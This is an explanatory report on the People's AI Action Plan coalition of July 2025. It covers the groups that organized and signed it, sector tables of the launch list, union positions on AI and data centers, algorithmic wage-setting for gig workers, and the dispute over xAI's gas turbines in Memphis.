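# Who Signed the People's AI Action Plan, and Why

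## What the statement said, who organized it and who signed

The People's AI Action Plan is a joint statement about artificial intelligence policy in the United States. A coalition of advocacy groups, research organizations and labor unions launched it on July 22, 2025, one day before the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (the White House plan). More than 90 organizations backed the statement at the launch, including the Service Employees International Union, Friends of the Earth and the Consumer Federation of America. They shared the complaint that technology companies were writing the government's AI policy, but they had no common program.

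### Two plans in two days

The White House plan began with an order that President Trump signed on January 23, 2025, in the first week of his second term. The order made it national policy to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" and gave three advisers 180 days to write a plan for doing so (Federal Register, 2025). More than 10,000 respondents answered the government's request for comments, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

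While officials drafted the White House plan, Republicans in Congress added a measure to the year's budget bill that would have barred states and localities from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years (the state-law moratorium). It also covered laws on automated decision systems, which are software that makes or shapes decisions about people in areas such as hiring or medical care. The House passed it. In the Senate, its backers tied it to a $42 billion broadband fund. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, objected that states would have to choose between enforcing their AI laws and drawing on the fund, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the measure. Microsoft and Meta had made it a top priority, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David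 Sacks had supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Kratsios and Sacks then signed the White House plan.

The coalition's organizers treated that vote as a public verdict on the technology industry. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, took its message to be "no more handouts" for Trump's allies in technology. That is a lot to infer from the vote. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, eventually voted to remove it, so the question was less settled than the score suggests. The opponents also had different reasons. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) recounted that Republican dissenters worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Seventeen Republican governors and the conservative Heritage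 Foundation also opposed the moratorium, though Heritage praised the White House plan three weeks later.

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. They said that private companies will have to build that ecosystem and that heavy early regulation would slow them down. They also blamed environmental permitting for making it almost impossible to build data centers and power plants fast enough. They promised well-paid construction jobs, retraining, and AI that complements workers instead of replacing them. They also proposed government testing of advanced models for national-security risks and new safeguards against engineered pathogens.

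The coalition criticized one clause of Trump's AI Action Plan more than any other. It directed federal agencies with AI funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective, though the plan also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had signed the People's AI Action Plan, and its reply, *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), called the clause a piece of the defeated moratorium. CSET, which had no stake in the coalition, also found that the clause closely mirrored the moratorium. It judged the early reaction to Trump's plan as a whole to be largely positive.

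The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from Amazon, Meta, Anthropic, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Chevron, the National Mining Association and dozens of others. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice had signed the rival People's AI Action Plan two days earlier.

### A statement without policies

The People's AI Action Plan is short. In the mission text, which the AI Now Institute printed in its press release, the signers say that American AI must deliver "first and foremost for the American people" and that "Big Tech and Big Oil lobbyists" must not write the rules. They say people need stable jobs, working public institutions, safe online spaces for children, and clean and affordable energy, and that the economy needs relief from technology monopolies. Their four broad aims are public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable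 future and security for all.

The release comes closest to making a demand in its background notes. The organizers wrote that teachers, workers, health-care providers, parents and the communities AI affects most should drive decisions about where to use it, and that those decisions may include never using some kinds of AI. They did not name a law or agency for doing this.

The obvious criticism is that the statement commits its signers to nothing. A member of Congress could agree with every sentence and still not know how to vote on a bill. Two signers could take opposite sides on whether to halt data center construction without contradicting the text. The White House plan, by contrast, assigned dozens of tasks to named departments.

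The organizers deliberately left the "concrete pathways", as they called them, to the work of the endorsing organizations, whose fields range from labor and climate to immigration and children's safety online. The coalition's website served as an index to that work. Common Dreams (2025), a progressive news outlet, listed twelve groups whose reports and campaigns the site featured. In New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025), the think tank's Open Technology Institute announced its signature and pointed readers to comments that New America's technology programs had already filed with the government. Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan* added free speech and access to reliable news to the list of things at risk, because the group works on monopoly power, including power over the press.

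A statement with little detail also suited the timing. The coalition wanted to speak before the White House did, so it had to condemn a plan the administration had not yet published. On the day of the launch, Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute with Sarah Myers West, told reporters to expect a plan "straight from Big Tech's mouth". Kak predicted in the AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* that whenever the coalition asked about jobs, air, water or children, the reply would be "But what about China?"

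Kak's forecast was fairly accurate. Deregulation, faster permits and rivalry with China appear throughout the White House plan. The forecast did not include the sections on retraining workers and testing models, which the coalition had to address afterwards. Myers West dismissed the retraining the next day as "a feint at economic populism".

### The AI Now Institute and the argument about power

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organization that studies the power of AI companies, was central to the coalition. Myers West told Hendrix (2025), in *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends*, that AI Now and other organizations had "co-convened" it after seeing signs of what the administration would propose. Press accounts of the launch credit AI Now with helping to lead and organize the coalition.

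The release quotes people from four groups. Myers West and Kak spoke for AI Now, and Branch for Public Citizen. Cathy Kennedy, president of the union National Nurses United, objected to hospitals using patients as "guinea pigs" for untested AI. KeShaun Pearson of Memphis Community Against Pollution, a local environmental group, spoke about the damage data centers do in communities with a long history of oppression.

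Some of these organizations had worked together before the statement. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), a "shadow report" published in May 2024, responded to a Senate roadmap on AI policy. Nine of its thirteen contributing organizations, including AI Now, Accountable Tech, Color Of Change and Friends of the Earth, were also members of the coalition in July 2025.

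*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) made the fuller argument seven weeks before the launch. It told people already fighting corporate consolidation, economic injustice and rising authoritarianism that they would lose if they ignored AI. It argued that developers have improved AI mainly by making it bigger, which takes computing power, data and scarce talent. A handful of companies control all of these, so newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic end up depending on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for backing. According to the report, employers, landlords, banks and government agencies then use the systems on people who cannot opt out and often cannot contest the result. It said AI is mostly "used on us, not by us", a phrase the organizers repeated in the July release.

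The debate should therefore be about whether the power behind a product such as ChatGPT is accountable to anyone, not about whether the product is useful. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, the closing chapter of the same work, sums this up by calling AI "a fight about power, not progress."

Focusing on who makes decisions about AI, rather than on the technology itself, gives a nurse whose hospital buys diagnostic software and a family living beside a new data center the same grievance, often against the same few companies. Kak had wanted AI to have this broader relevance. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, Kak said the public had to see AI as something "affecting people's material lives", because lobbying for better policy would fail without organized grassroots support.

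Members of the other groups also contributed to the argument. Brennan and colleagues thanked people from eighteen other organizations that later joined the launch, and one person from National Nurses United.

The administration's answer to the charge of concentrated power is that heavy regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", as Vice President JD Vance said in February 2025, because large firms can afford to comply and small ones cannot. The White House quoted his remark approvingly and proposed to help small companies by promoting AI models that anyone may download and by making it easier to buy computing time without a long contract. AI Now replies that a startup with a free model still rents its computers from the largest firms and depends on those firms to reach customers. The two sides disagree about how much open models and cheaper computing would reduce the largest firms' power,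 and neither document settles that factual question.

*Artificial Power* also argues that AI often fails at basic tasks and that the industry is a bubble. The models of 2026 have made the claim about basic tasks outdated. The argument about power still stands, because Brennan and colleagues said it holds whether or not the technology works.

AI Now belongs to a cluster of tech-accountability groups, nonprofits that mainly examine and challenge the conduct and power of technology companies. Data & Society, also in New York, does social research on data and automation, and its staff had been following the push for data centers in Pennsylvania. The Algorithmic Justice League grew out of Joy Buolamwini's research showing that facial-analysis software made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google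 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Accountable Tech is a campaign group that first focused on social media companies. Groups like these supplied the coalition with much of its research and vocabulary. They needed unions and neighborhood organizations partly because they have few members of their own to mobilize.

### The launch list

AI Now published a list of the coalition's members (the launch list) below its press release. The organizers gave the number of organizations as "90+", but the list has 88 names. It leaves out at least two backers. One is New America's Open Technology Institute. The other is National Nurses United, although the release quotes its president and the coalition's site featured its work.

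The table sorts the 88 names by sector. Each group appears once, under its main subject. A group that could fit under two subjects is classified by the people it represents, so Amazon Employees for Climate Justice counts as a worker group and the United Church of Christ's media ministry as a faith group. Other sortings are possible and would move a few names between rows. Italics mark the groups that had also signed a May 2025 letter against the state-law moratorium.

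| Sector | On the launch list | Also on the May letter | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | 4 | 2 | *AFT* (teachers, health and public employees), American Association of University Professors, *Service Employees International Union*, Writers Guild of America East |
| Other worker groups | 8 | 6 | *Amazon Employees for Climate Justice*, Collective Action in Tech, *National Employment Law Project*, *PowerSwitch Action*, *Sugar Law Center*, Tech Workers Coalition, *Towards Justice*, *Working Partnerships USA* |
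| Environmental groups | 9 | 2 | Center for Biological Diversity, Clean Air Council, Climate Justice Alliance, *Friends of the Earth*, Georgia Conservation Voters, Green America, Just Transition Northwest Indiana, Memphis Community Against Pollution, *Stand.earth* |
| Tech-accountability groups | 19 | 6 | A People's Guide to Tech, Accountable Tech, AI for the People, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Athena Coalition, Blood in the Machine, *California Initiative for Technology & Democracy*, Center on Resilience and Digital Justice, *Data & Society*, *Distributed AI Research Institute*, People's Tech Project, Stop Gen AI, *Tech Justice Law Project*, *Tech Oversight Project*, Tech Solidarity Lab, *TechEquity*, TechTonic Justice, Upturn |
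| Privacy, digital-rights and consumer groups | 11 | 8 | *Center for Democracy & Technology*, Citizens Action Coalition, *Consumer Federation of America*, *Demand Progress Education Fund*, Ekō, *Electronic Privacy Information Center*, *Fight for the Future*, *Free Press*, Mothers Against Media Addiction, *Public Citizen*, *Public Knowledge* |
| Civil-rights, disability and legal-aid groups | 13 | 5 | *Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC*, Color Of Change, Community Legal Aid Society (Delaware), *Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund*, Just Futures Law, Kairos, *Kapor Center Advocacy*, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, MediaJustice, *National Organization for Women*, New Disabled South, People For the American Way, *William E. Morris Institute for Justice* |
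| Economic-justice and antimonopoly groups | 12 | 6 | Action Center on Race and the Economy, *American Economic Liberties Project*, Chips Communities United, Economic Security California, *Economic Security Project*, *Greenlining Institute*, *Institute for Local Self-Reliance*, *Local Progress*, Open Markets Institute, Oxfam America, *P Street*, Revolving Door Project |
| Academic, education and civic-technology groups | 7 | 0 | Atlanta Interdisciplinary AI Network, BetaNYC, Civics of Technology, Collaborative Research Center for Resilience, Emory Digital Humanities Lab, Institute on Race, Power and Political Economy, Temple University Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology |
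| Investor, faith and peace groups | 5 | 3 | Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space, *Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility*, *Investor Alliance for Human Rights*, Open MIC, *United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry* |
| **Total** | **88** | **38** | |

Tech-accountability groups are the largest category, at a little over a fifth of the list. Only four unions are listed, but the largest represent far more people than any other organization in the table.

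### The May letter and the missing names

Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter dated May 19, is the best available check on how new this coalition was. It carried 142 names and asked Congress only to reject the moratorium on state AI laws. Of the 88 groups on the July launch list, 38 had signed the letter, 34 in their own name and four through a sister organization. More than half of the July coalition had not signed it.

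The overlap is greatest among the privacy, digital-rights and consumer groups (eight of eleven) and among the worker groups. This fits the letter's subject, since such groups had been pressing states for the laws that Congress proposed to freeze. Among the environmental groups the overlap is two of nine, or three of ten if the Amazon employees' climate group is counted. Two other environmental groups, 350.org and Greenpeace USA, signed the May letter but do not appear on the launch list. The environmental groups that joined in July were of a different sort, several of them local, and their concern about AI was data centers and the power plants that supply them.

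By contrast, of the about sixteen unions, union locals and labor councils that signed the May letter, only the AFT and the Service Employees also signed the People's AI Action Plan. Actors' Equity, the American Federation of Musicians and a Teamsters local were among those that signed only the letter. This may be partly because the two texts asked for different kinds of agreement. The letter's signers admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree" about other parts of the budget bill, but they agreed on one vote. The People's AI Action Plan asked for no vote. It presented a worldview and named opponents, which is harder to endorse for a union whose members build data centers or one that has a partnership with an AI company.

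The same difference may help explain why two groups from the AI-safety side, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, are missing from the July list. Both lobby on severe risks from advanced AI as well as everyday harms. They signed in May, when Demand Progress and its co-signers warned of AI-aided cyberattacks and biological weapons along with discrimination and unfair rents. The July mission text does not mention the severe risks, and AI Now had complained of too much attention to "hypothetical worlds". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large alliance of civil-rights organizations, also signed in May but not in July. The AFL-CIO (the country's main federation of unions), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Sierra Club are on neither list.

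None of this shows that anyone refused. AI Now itself did not sign the May letter, even though Myers West called the moratorium a "ludicrous proposition". A staff member of the New York Civil Liberties Union, the ACLU's state affiliate, had contributed to *Artificial Power*. The coalition also kept growing. On July 23 Myers West told Hendrix that it had "over 100" members, and civictech.guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025), a directory entry last edited in March 2026, gives "130+". Neither count came with names, so some of the absentees may have joined after the first day.

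## Labor unions and worker groups

Five unions backed the People's AI Action Plan at the launch, counting National Nurses United. Together they represent about four million people, almost all of them in the Service Employees and the AFT. All five belong to the AFL-CIO, directly or through another union, and its member unions represent about 15 million workers. The five therefore represent roughly a quarter of the federation's members, but the federation itself did not back the plan. Most of the unions that did not sign want similar rules for AI at work to those that did. They disagree about the growth of the AI industry because some unions' members earn their living building its data centers.

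### Nurses and untested software

National Nurses United, which has more than 225,000 members, opposed AI in its members' workplaces earlier and more forcefully than most unions. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces this opposition to 2004, when the hospital company Kaiser Permanente introduced electronic health records in California. Nurses rely on these records when handing over patients between shifts, but the software also makes some decisions that staff would otherwise make, such as when a patient goes home or how many nurses a ward needs. The union had been arguing about algorithms for years before hospitals added AI to their records.

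National Nurses United's *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care* describes staffing software that estimates how sick each patient is from charts that nurses rarely have time to update as they work, so a hospital may assign too few nurses. Programs that predict a patient's decline raise false alarms and miss signs a nurse would notice at the bedside, such as skin tone or the smell of the patient's breath. When the software is wrong, the nurse's license may be at risk, because the hospital and the software company might refuse to accept liability.

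In 2024 National Nurses United surveyed about 2,300 of its members, and 29 percent said they could not override the software when they disagreed with it. The sample is not neutral, because the union was already campaigning on AI. The answers also cannot show how often the software was right, though nurses do know whether their hospital lets them override it.

National Nurses United's *Nurses and Patients' Bill of Rights* lists seven rights. A regulator would have to test and approve new technology before hospitals could use it, and developers and hospitals would have to prove that it was safe. Patients would have to opt in before anyone used AI to diagnose or treat them. Nurses could override the software without risking discipline. The most ambitious of the union's demands is that unions bargain over whether a hospital adopts a technology, before the hospital chooses one.

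The union compares the testing rule to the approval of new drugs and says that almost no AI now undergoes such a check. That is an exaggeration, since the Food and Drug Administration reviews some diagnostic software as medical devices. But many of the union's complaints are about staffing and scheduling software, which does not need the agency's approval.

The main argument for AI nurses is that many places have too few nurses. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, have both promoted AI nurses for such areas. Nvidia and Hippocratic AI have offered virtual nurses at $9 an hour, while registered nurses earn about $40. The union wants a federal law that limits the number of patients per nurse, which it says would save lives and keep nurses from burning out and leaving. That could ease the shortage over time, but it would do little in the short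 term for a town that cannot recruit nurses.

The union got part of what it wanted in California. Its state affiliate sponsored two bills, which the legislature passed in 2026 over the opposition of hospitals, health plans and technology groups, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals. He vetoed the other, which would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe AI, according to Merchant (2026), *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*. Brian Merchant's newsletter, *Blood in the Machine*, is also on the launch list.

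### Teachers and the AI companies

The American Federation of Teachers has 1.8 million members, most of them in education. In 2024 it published guardrails for technology in schools, which call for protecting students' safety and privacy and leaving teaching decisions to teachers. In the summer of 2025 it signed the People's AI Action Plan and also partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025) reports that the companies are putting $23 million over five years into free AI training for teachers and a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York City.

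The union argues that AI is already in classrooms and that teachers should learn to use it on their own terms. Adam Aguilera, a teacher in Washington State who belongs to the larger National Education Association, also argued for training. He told Mills Rodrigo that schools are far behind in teaching people about AI and that teachers and students risk being left behind.

Critics object that the companies are paying to train their own future customers. The arrangement looks worse beside the coalition's statement, which says technology lobbyists must not write the rules for AI, because technology companies are funding lessons on how to use it. The AFT has still opposed the companies despite their funding. It signed the May 2025 letter against the state-law moratorium that Microsoft wanted, and later joined the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signers also include the conservative media figure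 Steve Bannon, according to the newspaper Dawn. If the partnership has softened the union's position, it has most likely done so on data centers, where the union's president has declined to support a national halt.

### Service workers, writers and professors

The Service Employees International Union represents about two million people, including hospital staff, janitors and public employees. Its president, April Verrett, has called for "worker-led technology adoption", which leaves open how much power workers would have. A 2026 California bill shows one form it could take. The bill would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affected their workers, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

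Newsom did sign several other bills that California unions had sought. According to Merchant, one stops employers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight, and another bans AI that monitors or predicts workers' emotions. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) is a fair summary of the number of bills he signed. But the vetoed bills on nurses and on notice would both have given workers or their unions a way to step in when an employer used AI, whereas the laws he signed mostly limit what the employer may do with it.

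The Writers Guild of America East has only several thousand members, but it won one of the best-known union agreements on AI. It went on strike in 2023 with the Writers Guild of America West. Under the contract that followed, studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them if material they are given came from AI. These terms do not cover writers outside the contract.

The American Association of University Professors, which has been affiliated with the AFT since 2022, wants faculty to have a say in which AI systems universities adopt. A law that Newsom signed in September 2026 forbids California State University administrators from replacing professors with AI.

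### Pay set by algorithm

Most people who drive for Uber or take nursing shifts through an app have no union, so contracts like the writers' are of little use to them. Several worker groups on the launch list focus on these workers. The National Employment Law Project (NELP) does research and legal advocacy, PowerSwitch Action is a network of local organizing groups, and Towards Justice is a legal nonprofit in Denver.

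In February 2025, NELP, Towards Justice and eleven other organizations published *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages*. Seven of the thirteen later appeared on the launch list. The report argues that companies can use personal data and algorithms to pay each person as little as possible, and it calls on states to ban the practice. The law professors Veena Dubal and Zephyr Teachout wrote it with David Seligman of Towards Justice, Sarah Myers West of AI Now and others.

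Uber's drivers are the most studied case. They used to earn a set rate per mile and per minute. In July 2022 Uber began introducing "upfront pricing", in which the app offers a driver a sum for each trip, set by an algorithm separately from the passenger's fare. Drivers have put their phones side by side and seen the app offer them different pay for the same ride. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in 2024 that the company could get better at targeting "different trips to different drivers" based on their behavior. His remark describes offering drivers different trips, not paying them differently for the same trip. Uber denies that it personalizes fares.

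PowerSwitch Action and a partner group, Gig Workers Rising, surveyed 2,552 Uber drivers across the country in 2025. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* described how they did it. They recruited drivers through Facebook ads and accepted only US residents who had driven at least ten hours a week for the past three months. Applicants also had to answer questions that a real driver would know. The main results were:

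- 72 percent said it had become harder than a year earlier to earn the same amount on the app.
- Of those who had turned down low fares, 73 percent said the app then offered them fewer rides or kept offering low ones.
- A third said offers slowed down as they got close to earning a bonus.
- 78 percent said driving for Uber felt like gambling.

Uber called the sample unrepresentative and said it did not adequately account for part-timers, who the company says are most of its drivers. That is a reasonable objection to applying the percentages to all drivers, and people with a grievance may also be more likely to answer an ad. The objection about part-timers matters less for drivers who depend on the work. The bigger weakness is that drivers who see fewer offers cannot tell whether the algorithm is sending them fewer because they declined a ride or because business is slow. Uber denies that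 it slows offers to drivers who decline rides.

Researchers at the University of Oxford found that Uber's share of each fare in Britain, once fixed at 25 percent, ranged from 29 percent to more than 50 percent after it changed its pricing. NELP's *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates* (2025) reports that average weekly earnings in the United States fell between 2023 and 2024, from $531 to $513 for Uber drivers and from $370 to $318 for Lyft drivers. NELP blames upfront pricing. But these figures alone don't establish the cause, because weekly earnings also fall when people drive fewer hours, and Uber had already adopted upfront pricing before 2023.

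The practice has spread beyond drivers. Nurses who find shifts through apps such as Clipboard Health and ShiftKey bid against each other, and the lowest bid sets the pay, according to NELP's *To Make New York More Affordable*.

Colorado's legislature passed a bill in 2026 against using algorithms and personal data to set an individual's price or wage, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it. The bill would also have required companies that used wage-setting software to let workers see, correct and challenge the data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting*. Route Fifty's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026) reported that Polis thought the bill was so broad that it would punish companies for charging some people less as well as for charging others more. The same problem applies to wages, since a company can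 use data to offer someone a bonus. The bill's supporters would have to show that workers lose more from such systems than they gain, and the research on drivers is the best evidence they have.

### Why labor did not sign as a bloc

The AFL-CIO was making its own plans when the coalition launched. In July 2025 it set up a task force to help state lawmakers write rules on AI at work. Lorena Gonzalez, its co-chair, compared the threat from AI to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement that many unions blame for sending factory jobs to Mexico. In October the federation followed with its "Workers First Initiative on AI". According to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush*, the initiative calls for human review of automated decisions, openness about the data employers collect and a ban on using AI surveillance against unions. It also calls for serious retraining and for intellectual property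 rights for artists and performers whose work or likeness AI companies use.

Almost any signer of the People's AI Action Plan could accept that list, but the AFL-CIO's tone is different. It says AI could make work "better and safer", and it does not treat the industry as an opponent. Some in the industry's camp still found its approach too hostile. Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank close to technology companies, said of the task force's work that limiting AI would slow wage and economic growth. He wanted unions to press Congress for better help for displaced workers instead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*.

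Data centers are a harder issue for the federation. Mills Rodrigo (2026) argued in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that its leaders have held back from the public opposition to data centers because their own unions disagree. Spending on data-center construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction shrank by nearly 8 percent in the year to June. Data centers are the part of the market still hiring electricians, plumbers and carpenters, who often go from one temporary job to the next.

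In March 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions, an alliance of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for the data-center campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan. Construction unions have also lobbied against moratoriums on new data centers.

Two union officials disagreed publicly about data centers that summer. Don Slaiman, political coordinator of an electricians' local in the Washington area, wrote in *The New York Times* that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support data centers. His local has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of data centers in Northern Virginia. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in *The Guardian* that labor should unite against building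 them because of the technology they make possible.

Slaiman argues more convincingly that data centers create jobs than that they serve the public. Streaming and online banking existed long before the current boom, so they do not show that the country needs this many new data centers. The problem with Turner's position is that a halt would put construction workers out of work at once, while office workers would benefit only if it slowed their employers' use of AI. The AFL-CIO cannot easily ask some members to give up their current work to protect others from losses that may come later.

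The same split exists among the unions that signed the People's AI Action Plan. AFT president Randi Weingarten appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill for a national data-center moratorium, but said in the summer of 2026 that the AFT does not support one. National Nurses United has asked for protections to keep data centers from raising electricity prices, harming communities or destroying the environment. A union could support such conditions on construction without wanting it to stop.

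All of this explains the AFL-CIO's caution in 2026 better than its absence in July 2025, which came before the agreements with OpenAI. But the construction unions' interest was already clear. The month the coalition launched, the electricians' president, Kenneth Cooper, wrote that AI and clean energy offered a "historic opportunity" to expand the union. Cooper would have found it hard to sign a statement that blamed AI for harm to air and water.

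### The 2026 letter to Congress

In the spring of 2026 the AFL-CIO and part of the coalition did sign a letter to Congress together. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions, led the letter with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other organizations. The version in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) has 42 names, including two added after the letter went to Congress.

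Fourteen of the 42 are on the launch list:

| Sector | Groups from the launch list that signed |
|---|---|
| Unions and other worker groups | AFT, Service Employees International Union, National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA |
| Tech-accountability groups | California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, Data & Society, TechTonic Justice |
| Privacy, digital-rights and consumer groups | Center for Democracy & Technology, Consumer Federation of America, Public Citizen |
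| Investor, faith and economic-justice groups | Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, Open MIC, Oxfam America, United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry |

Eleven of these had also signed the May 2025 letter against the moratorium on state AI laws. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the two AI-safety groups missing from the July list, had signed that letter too, and both signed again in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of superintelligent AI, was a late addition. The Writers Guild of America West signed, but the Writers Guild of America East did not.

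States' right to make their own AI laws was again under threat. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over such laws. National Nurses United's *NNU on Trump executive order seeking to ban state A.I. regulation* called the order a danger to patients. The administration then proposed a national framework that would sharply limit what states could do. The Economic Policy Institute and its co-signers asked Congress for a federal law that would be "a floor, not a ceiling", protecting workers everywhere and leaving states free to go further. They praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labor market data. They also urged a new House Democratic commission on AI to give weight to members who know labor policy.

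The letter did not tell Congress which bill to pass. The four lead groups have since begun to add specifics, with one brief on unemployment insurance and another on union bargaining. The second, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 30, 2026), recommends the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would make it easier to form a union. The letter does not mention data centers, so the AFL-CIO could sign for both electricians and office workers.

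## Environmental and local community groups

Most of the environmental groups on the launch list had done little work on AI policy before. They became involved because of data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. A large one can use as much electricity as a city, and may need new power plants and a steady supply of cooling water. That is why the mission text in the AI Now Institute's release mentions "the air we breathe and the water we drink" alongside jobs and monopolies.

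### Electricity, water and the permitting order

American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the national total, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center. That was about three times as much as in 2014. The laboratory expected the share to reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028, depending on how many AI chips companies installed. Data centers also consumed about 17 billion gallons of water for cooling in 2023, and the power plants that supplied them consumed roughly twelve times as much.

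Data centers can raise household bills because a utility that builds a power plant for one usually recovers the cost from all its customers over decades. If the data center closes early or uses less power than planned, households can end up paying for capacity they never needed.

On July 23, 2025, the day the White House plan came out, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers and the power plants that serve them. The order covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million. It told agencies to look for ways to exempt these projects from environmental review, to offer federal land, and to revise clean-air and clean-water rules that delay them. Trump predicted that builders would say "this is too fast", according to Hendrix.

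Ryan Gerety directs the Athena Coalition, a group on the launch list that works with communities facing data centers. Gerety told Hendrix that the order let a few giant companies do as they liked "with no public input, with no state oversight". That overstates what a president can do. Most data centers stand on private land, where local governments control the zoning and state or county agencies issue the air permits. Gerety had a stronger case about the White House plan's clause on state AI rules. Under that clause, a state could lose federal money if it limited data centers' water use or protected other customers from the centers' power costs.

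### Memphis Community Against Pollution and xAI

Memphis Community Against Pollution began as a campaign against an oil pipeline. In 2020 two energy companies planned to run it through Boxtown, a Black neighborhood in southwest Memphis founded by formerly enslaved people. Residents organized, and the companies dropped the plan in 2021. One of the campaign's founders, Justin J. Pearson, is now a state representative. His brother KeShaun runs the group and spoke for it at the launch of the People's AI Action Plan.

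In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned a former Electrolux factory in the same part of the city into Colossus, a supercomputer for training its chatbot, Grok. xAI wanted more power than the grid could supply at first, so it brought in natural gas turbines, which give off nitrogen oxides that help form smog. The Memphis area already failed the national smog standard, and South Memphis had high asthma rates and a cancer risk four times the national average, according to the NAACP (2025), the civil-rights organization.

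xAI had installed 35 turbines without a permit. The Shelby County Health Department said it did not need one, because the Clean Air Act exempts "nonroad engines", a category that usually means construction equipment, small generators and lawn mowers. On July 2, 2025, the department gave the company a permit for 15 permanent turbines. Two weeks later, and six days before the coalition launched, the NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, a Black-led environmental group, appealed. Their lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center argued that the exemption does not cover turbines of that size. They also said the department had treated the site as a new, minor source of pollution when it was already running and polluting, which spared xAI stricter review.

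The company called the appeal "baseless" and "politically driven" in a statement to the television station WREG. It said it had already shut down the temporary turbines, and that pollution controls on the 15 permanent ones would make the plant the lowest-emitting of its type in the country. Low emissions from the permanent turbines would not show whether the temporary ones had been legal.

The county's Air Pollution Control Board heard the appeal on December 15, 2025, and dismissed it by six votes to one. A lawyer for xAI called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", and the health department's lawyer said the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had advised that such turbines needed no permit, the Tri-State Defender reported. No member of the public had submitted a card to speak for xAI, so the chairman called on people whose names the company had supplied, according to the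 Memphis Flyer. One of them, the head of the regional workforce board, praised the company's work on job training. A photograph published by the local news site MLK50 shows KeShaun Pearson in the audience.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the air had worsened. xAI's lawyers said it had improved since the turbines arrived, citing a federal air-quality website and a city study that found no dangerous pollutants in three parts of Memphis. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025), a *TIME* investigation, reported data tying the data center to surges in pollution nearby. Both could be right, because air quality can improve across a region while it gets worse in a neighborhood downwind of the turbines. The long history of industry in South Memphis also makes it hard to trace anyone's illness to xAI. *Youth Activism Pushes Memphis Fight Against Elon Musk's xAI Data Center* (Zissu,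 2026) profiled Ra'Kelle Miller, a young activist with Pearson's group who spent six days in the hospital after an asthma attack. Her case shows why residents fear more pollution, though it does not establish what caused the attack.

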